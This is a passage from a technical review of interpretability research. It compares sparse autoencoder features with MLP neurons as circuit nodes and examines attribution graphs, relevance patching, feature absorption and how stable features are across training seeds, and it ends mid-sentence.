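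Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so a graph explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan would have to include the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues find such features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. They also suggest looking for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed, the kind of switch that Li's method predicts.

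### Testing a graph on the original model

Even when the local replacement model matches the original exactly on a prompt, the two may respond differently to an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them in the original model. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "36+59=". The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. But the new digit does not always follow a simple rule. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

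The researchers keep attention fixed during these interventions, so the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the decoder directions and encoder row that define the edge. A successful test of a direct effect is therefore not strong evidence. Effects that pass through an intermediate feature are a better test. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

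The local replacement model predicts an intervention's effects on the original model less accurately in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences then grew considerably. The researchers also often had to set features to negative values instead of zero to change an answer, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

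Cross-layer transcoders carry a further risk, because a feature that writes to many layers at once can skip steps that the model actually takes. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from layer-by-layer transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not. If the model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but wrong about the mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski found what they describe as preliminary evidence of a related problem in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. In their tests on ordinary transcoders, the features that resembled neurons were the ones that matched the MLP layer's own computation.

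## Are features better nodes than neurons?

Training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of computation, and each dictionary leaves error terms that nobody can label. A model's own neurons need no extra training. Features are worth using despite these drawbacks if a circuit needs fewer features than neurons to explain the same behaviour, or if people find features easier to understand.

### The agreement experiment

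Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject ("The parents are"). In two others, a phrase or a clause separates them ("The secretaries near the cars have"). In the fourth, the verb belongs to a subject inside a clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). For each kind, they used integrated gradients to estimate every node's effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold. They did this first with features as nodes, then with neurons.

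They scored each circuit by its faithfulness. This means setting every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset, running the model, and measuring its preference m for the correct verb form:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

In the empty circuit, every node has its average value. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 1.6 for the chosen circuit, then faithfulness is (1.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.5.

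Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from a feature circuit destroyed the model's performance on the task, but with neurons it took hundreds. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

A separate experiment used features to repair a classifier of people's professions. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier had mostly learned gender and was only 61.9 percent accurate on balanced data. Deleting the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for deleting neurons.

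The count of 100 nodes understates how much the circuit contains, because some of those nodes are error terms. Each error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, so three of them hold about as many numbers as 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and they tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

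They examined one circuit in detail, for sentences in which a clause separates the subject from the verb. To keep the number of labels manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. These nodes formed an understandable mechanism. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause begins or ends and help carry the subject's number past it, and a third group promotes the matching verb forms. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it explained much less than half of the behaviour.

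### Which neurons?

Another problem is that Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. As explained at the start, these vectors have no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect their coordinates to be good nodes. The experiment did not include the neurons that do have a privileged basis, which are the hidden activations inside the MLP layer.

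An MLP layer multiplies each hidden activation by a whole column of its output matrix, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. If a single hidden neuron encodes that the subject is plural, its contribution is spread over nearly all the output coordinates. A circuit built from those coordinates then needs thousands of nodes to preserve that neuron's contribution.

Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of sentence, finding circuits on 300 sentence pairs and testing them on 40 others. Each circuit took its nodes from one source, such as the hidden activations, the MLP outputs or the SAE features of the MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates at similar faithfulness, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

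Most of the advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features may therefore come from a weak baseline. The exact share is unknown because the two studies used different models and SAEs, but a factor of 100 is larger than the gap Marks and colleagues reported.

### An MLP layer is already an encoder-decoder pair

Llama's MLP layers compute

h = SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x)

m = W_out h

where the multiplication in the first line is entry by entry, and SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth relative of ReLU. The first line is an encoder that turns the input x into coefficients. The second line is a decoder, and the columns of W_out are its dictionary. Since the layer's real output is m, the error is exactly zero. The pair reads the layer's input and writes its output, as a transcoder does, but it is the computation itself instead of an approximation of it.

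The encoder resembles that of a gated SAE. One linear map determines how far the gate opens, and another supplies the amount that the gate scales. However, the gate is smooth and the amount can be negative, so a neuron can write its direction with either sign. This is why some researchers treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles".

Using these neurons as nodes avoids the shrinkage of trained dictionaries, the reconstruction error that has to be carried through the graph, and the risk that the dictionary computes the output in a different way from the model. But the layer's design doesn't force the coefficients to be sparse. SiLU is zero only when its input is exactly zero, so practically every neuron has a nonzero coefficient on every token. The circuit can be small only if most of those coefficients have little effect on the behaviour being studied, and finding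 the ones that matter requires an accurate attribution method.

### Relevance patching

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and features with relevance patching (RelP), a method that they and another group developed at the same time. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a node's value by a slope:

effect ≈ (slope of m in a linearised model) × (a′ − a)

The linearised model produces the same output as the original on the given input, but its nonlinear parts are held constant when computing gradients. RelP fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors. For SiLU, it writes the output as zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and fixes σ(z).

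The SiLU rule helps most where an ordinary gradient is misleading. At z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, and its slope is zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that changing z to 0 will have no effect, but the output rises by 0.28. The SiLU rule holds σ(z) fixed at 0.22, so the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by the change of 1.28 gives the correct increase of 0.28.

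For products, RelP also halves the slope for each factor. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, removing either factor lowers the result by 6, so without halving, the two gradient scores would add up to 12, twice the product. Halving gives each factor a score of 3. With these rules, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared RelP's estimates with the measured effects of replacing each value. They tested eight models on 100 pairs of prompts each, using a choice between two names like the earlier example of Alice and Bob. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. That is an extreme case, but RelP did better across all eight models, especially on MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the integrated gradients in Arora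 and colleagues' experiment needed ten.

In that experiment, a RelP circuit of about 200 hidden neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons almost completely destroyed the behaviour. RelP only slightly improved the results for SAEs trained on the MLP outputs, so features no longer had a clear advantage over neurons. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported this conclusion.

The attention layers ran normally in these tests, so the 200 neurons account only for the contribution of the MLP layers. The connections are also much harder to read than the node count suggests. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed weak edges, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent.

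They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The trace found 257 neurons, not counting 12 they had manually excluded from their circuits. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas, and saying "Austin". Steering each group changed the model's top answer as expected, except for the group about states in general. Surprisingly, changing the activation of a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 questions about different cities.

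The groups match those that Anthropic found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model, which suggests that finding such a mechanism does not require trained features. The reading is still selective, because more than nine tenths of the neurons in the traced circuit are not among the 23. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

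### What remains for attention and the residual stream

Attention has no equivalent of the MLP's hidden neurons. A researcher can rotate the vectors that a head adds up and undo the rotation in its output matrix without changing the head's output, so the coordinates of these vectors are as arbitrary as those of the output.

A graph that holds the attention weights fixed, as attribution graphs do, can trace the residual stream back to neurons and token embeddings. But an attention head may receive the information that a subject is plural from hundreds of neurons. An SAE feature can represent that information as a single node, whereas the neuron graph shows only the hundreds of edges that pass through the head.

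The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAE features are better than coordinates for isolating a variable in the residual stream. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and researchers think that some part of the stream represents whether to carry a one. They also run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and copy that part of the stream from this run into the first. If the part they copied holds the carry variable and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

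A trained mask selects which coordinates, principal components or SAE features to copy. A fourth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns perpendicular directions from examples of the variable. The table gives the average score over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The science questions come from a multiple-choice test for schoolchildren.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | PCA | SAE |
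|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | Gemma 2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Position of the correct option | Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
| Carrying a one | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) |

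On the science questions, SAE features average 9 to 14 points below the stream's own coordinates. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but here "neuron" again means any coordinate of a hidden vector. Their result does not cover the MLP's hidden neurons.

Arbitrary coordinates can do this well because the mask can combine any number of them and the score does not reward using few units. A set of coordinates can contain a variable even if none of them means anything by itself. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against relying on public SAEs to isolate a known variable, but weak evidence about which units make the smallest or most readable graph.

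DAS has the highest average in five of the six rows, but it works only if researchers already know which variable to look for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* aimed to find mechanisms that nobody had anticipated, which a supervised method cannot do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reviews later entries to the benchmark, which improved substantially on the original results by using nonlinear functions during training. So fixed directions may not be the best way to isolate a variable in the stream.

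### How readable are hidden neurons?

Small neuron circuits are useful only if researchers can work out what the neurons do. In 2023, they seemed unable to do this for most neurons. Bricken and colleagues' rater could not interpret the typical neuron, and in an OpenAI project that Nick Cammarata started, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

By contrast, the October 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* found that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and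 "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata retrained the image model Inception v1 with ordinary architectural improvements, the same size and the same training data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mixed concepts arbitrarily.

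The 90 percent figure is imprecise because, as Cammarata explains, it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is a matter of judgment whether these count as one thing or three.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 percent, and estimated that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Since the model was the same, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

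Neel Nanda suspects that the essay uses a looser standard. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda finds that several of its examples still look polysemantic and calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". In Hindustan Times, Nanda also objects that even if researchers can explain part of what a neuron does, they cannot easily guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This second objection holds however the terms are defined, and it also applies to SAE features.

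Counting a neuron's jobs is therefore less informative than testing whether a description predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the alternative passages were random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions capture much of what the neurons do, but not all of it, even where the neurons fire strongly.

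Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other neurons involved and found that most neurons had either a single role or one role with far more influence than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Looking at what a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons summarise the text that activates them, which is the encoder's side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the decoder's side by asking which concepts a neuron adds to the residual stream. They checked their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

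One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the prediction. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, so this result is consistent with the older findings of polysemanticity. In a graph for a single prompt, then, a neuron can usually have one label, provided the label describes what the neuron contributes on that prompt.

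They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so graphs can connect neurons in distant layers without translating between them. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong generally required changing many of them. But the neurons involved tended to represent related concepts, so a group of them could still be readable.

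In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that adding neurons' output directions steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons each token needs

The strongest remaining argument for features is that far fewer features than neurons are active at once. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model can do without, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

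In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this still leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, plus a shared expert that the experiment did not alter. The cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base in the previous section had 289 to 452 active features per token across all 36 layers combined. However, they had fewer active units partly because they left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

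The reply also reports a test of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, that allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

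These counts measure what the model needs to predict text in general. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, such as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. But the graph depends more on the attribution method to pick out the right neurons when more of them are active on each token.

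## Are the features atomic?

Researchers often treat the features in a circuit graph as the smallest meaningful parts of a model's computation. To be atomic in this sense, a feature should not break up into simpler features, should reappear when someone retrains the dictionary, and should correspond to something the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "atomic" only for features that cannot be divided, and call a set of features canonical if it is also unique and complete. MLP neurons are fixed parts of the model, but a dictionary comes from a separate training run, so researchers have to test it for each of these properties.

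### Splitting and combining

Wider dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, as happened with base64 in the one-layer study. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied such splits in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using spelling, where the correct concept is easy to define. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for features that indicate a word's first letter. One SAE had two features for L, one active on capital L and the other on lower-case l.

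To find such cases automatically, they trained a classifier on the best feature for a letter and then added the next best. They counted a split if the second feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Such a split does little harm, since anyone who needs "starts with L" can use both features. But the training loss doesn't determine where splitting should stop.

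Leask and colleagues tested what a wider dictionary adds by inserting its features one at a time into a narrower one. A drop in squared error means the narrower dictionary lacked that information, while a rise means the new feature duplicates information the dictionary already had, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In the 1,536-feature SAE, 657 features had no close match in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

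Some of the other features each resembled several features of the narrower dictionary, so features had combined, whereas the usual account predicts that they split. Sparsity explains why. Suppose each vector is the sum of one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two to represent a blue square, with an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both L0 and the L1 norm are therefore lower with the nine compound features, even if colour and shape are independent.

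*Tree SAE* (2026) measures this kind of combining by averaging each decoder direction's highest cosine similarity to any other direction. In the example, the average is 0 for the six simple features. For the nine compound ones it is 0.5, because "blue square" shares half of its squared length with "blue circle".

### Absorption

Compound features for independent concepts require extra dictionary entries. If one concept implies another, an SAE can activate one fewer feature without adding entries, and the result is harder to notice.

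One Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 has a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. On the token "short", it is inactive, and a feature for variants of the word "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a small component along the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S. Its alignment with that direction is about a fifth of the main feature's, but its coefficient is about five times as large, so the two features contribute similar amounts along that direction. Deleting the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's direction, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is feature absorption, as in the earlier example of "mammal" and "pig".

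To see why training favours absorption, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The vector for most S words is p, and the vector for "short" is p + c. Two different pairs of features rebuild both vectors exactly:

| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Encoder rows | p and c | p − c and √2 c |
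| Coefficients on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Coefficients on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

With the encoder row p − c, the general feature scores 1 on ordinary S words and 0 on "short", so a linear map and a ReLU are enough to create the exception. If the general concept appears in 25 percent of inputs and the specific one in 5 percent, absorption lowers the average number of active features from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 norm from 0.30 to about 0.27.

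Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies in a toy experiment with four concepts and four features. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one concept appeared only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Separating the gate from the magnitude doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because absorption leaves one fewer feature active rather than just shrinking a coefficient. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have JumpReLU encoders, also show absorption.

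To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the linear classifier gets right but on which every feature for the token's first letter is inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature affected the model's answer far more than any other and was at least slightly aligned with the classifier. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1-trained SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1-trained and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it excludes cases where several features absorb the letter together or where the main feature weakens but stays active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first-letter information to the final token.

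In a circuit graph, absorption can make the same mechanism look different on different words. The graph for "sister" might include the "starts with S" node while the graph for "short" lacks it, even though the model uses the same information in both. The feature's strongest examples don't show the exception, so its label will look correct.

### Taking decoder directions apart

Leask and colleagues tested more directly whether features can be divided, by training an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions. Their meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The features for initial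 letters would be expected from absorption.

To check that a feature's parts fit the feature, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each part with the most similar feature from the ordinary SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

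This is good evidence that many features in wide dictionaries are at least partly compounds. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining 45 percent may be specific to Einstein, as c is specific to "short" in the example above. A meta-SAE is also trained only on the dictionary's decoder directions, so it doesn't show how the model uses them. Later layers can respond to a direction as a single unit even if it is a sum of readable parts.

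### Training again from another seed

The Arabic feature from the one-layer study had a close match in a second model, but one example is little evidence about a whole dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

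Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The features without a counterpart in the other SAE were less interpretable on average, but many were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

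Feature overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew wider or more features were active, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed individual features across many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature in one of them, the share of the other 95 that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 percent. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's, which also requires the encoder rows to match. Features that recurred in at least 95 percent of runs counted as stable, and those that recurred in at most 5 percent as unstable. The following SAEs had 16,384 features each and similar sparsity:

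| Selection rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k at once. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, which did not include gated SAEs, designs that explained more variance had fewer stable features.

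The ReLU SAE has the most repeatable features, but well-trained ReLU SAEs also had the most absorption of any design on SAEBench. These results are compatible because a feature can recur in every run and still have the wrong boundaries. In the example with "short", absorption lowers the loss, so training pushes toward it from any seed.

In the TopK SAEs, deleting unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Of their automatic explanations, 39 percent contained the word "substring" and 4 percent contained "phrase", compared with 11 and 32 percent for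 stable features.

Individual unstable features did not recur, but the region they occupied did. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for those of other runs almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using synthetic vectors in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of recurring. Many different sets of directions can rebuild the vectors in a plane, and each run learns one of these sets.

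In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features occupied 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. Knowing that a feature lies in that region therefore narrows its direction only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability comes from this kind of ambiguity.

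Even with a fixed seed, a change of units can lead to different features. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained SAEs on the same information in two coordinate systems. In one, the matrix that produces the output scores had stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others, so squared error weighted equal mistakes up to 10,000 times as heavily in some directions as in others. On synthetic data generated before the stretching, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.506 in the stretched coordinates and 0.913 after they undid the stretching. When they generated the data in the stretched coordinates instead, undoing the stretching made recovery worse. No choice of units is best for every dataset, and with a real model nobody knows which choice matches the model's concepts.

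### Random models and random dictionaries

A feature that recurs and has a clear meaning might still reflect the structure of text rather than anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* supports this concern by reporting similar interpretability scores for trained and random models, with the closest scores in the larger Pythia models. The scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, which destroyed any connection between a word and its vector.

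The scores may be similar because text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves this sparsity. An SAE could then find a readable feature for a word even though the model has learned nothing about it. But the features differed in later layers, where those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens while those in random models still responded to only one or a few.

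Repeatability separates the two cases more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, although many still received high interpretability scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They used three designs:

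- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature's encoder row is random, and only its threshold and the decoder learn.

The table gives average results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing and RAVEL are two of the SAEBench tests. Probing here uses one or five features, and guessing would score 0.5.

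| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In an automated interpretability test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they stress that they are criticizing the measures and not SAEs in general.

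The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, which covered two selection rules, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one feature and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

Some of the gaps are also larger than they look. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 45 percent more variance unexplained than the trained one. In probing with five features, the trained SAE scores 0.35 above chance and the soft-frozen one 0.22. On RAVEL, an edit that does nothing can apparently get about half the points, because the score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others alone. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and probed exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the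 trained version.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction t that is perpendicular to r, because it can be

0.8r + 0.6t

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves room for much learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691. The score for probing with one feature fell only to 0.637, and the RAVEL score only to 0.681.

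Probing and interpretability scores depend on the encoder, which was trained in both designs with a restricted decoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test for these two measures. With random encoder rows, only about 30 percent of features had interpretability scores above 0.7, so training clearly improves interpretability. But random rows still gave a probing score of 0.638, well above chance, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by luck.

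Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions (3 of the 3,200 for BatchTopK), while TopK found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43 percent and the other designs found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common directions.

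This success does not show that TopK is the best choice for language models, where its frozen versions came as close to its trained version as the other designs' frozen versions came to theirs. Results on synthetic data also depend on the setup. Matryoshka matched the true directions best in SynthSAEBench's original study, but worst when Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on the benchmark.

### The error term and curved concepts

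A complete set of features would leave only noise in the error term, but part of a real error term consists of concepts that the dictionary has missed. The smallest SAE in Leask and colleagues' study, for example, lacked the "make sure" feature. Its squared error was 2.70 on inputs where the feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The error of the larger SAE, which has the feature, rose by only half as much. The pattern was similar on average for all 657 features that the smaller SAE lacked. An error node in a circuit graph may therefore carry the information that would explain the model's answer.

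A wider dictionary can recover some of these concepts, but probably not everything. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others, who found that part of the error cannot be decomposed linearly. If they are right, adding more features of the same kind will not remove that part, because it does not consist of missing directions.

Some concepts may not fit on a single line to begin with. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a group of GPT-2 features reconstructs the vectors for the days of the week as a circle, so that the week's cyclical order shows up in the geometry. Seven features, one for each day, could cover the seven points. A quantity that varies continuously around a circle, as the time of day might, is harder to cover. If only one feature is active at a time and k directions are evenly spaced around the circle, the squared error can be as large as

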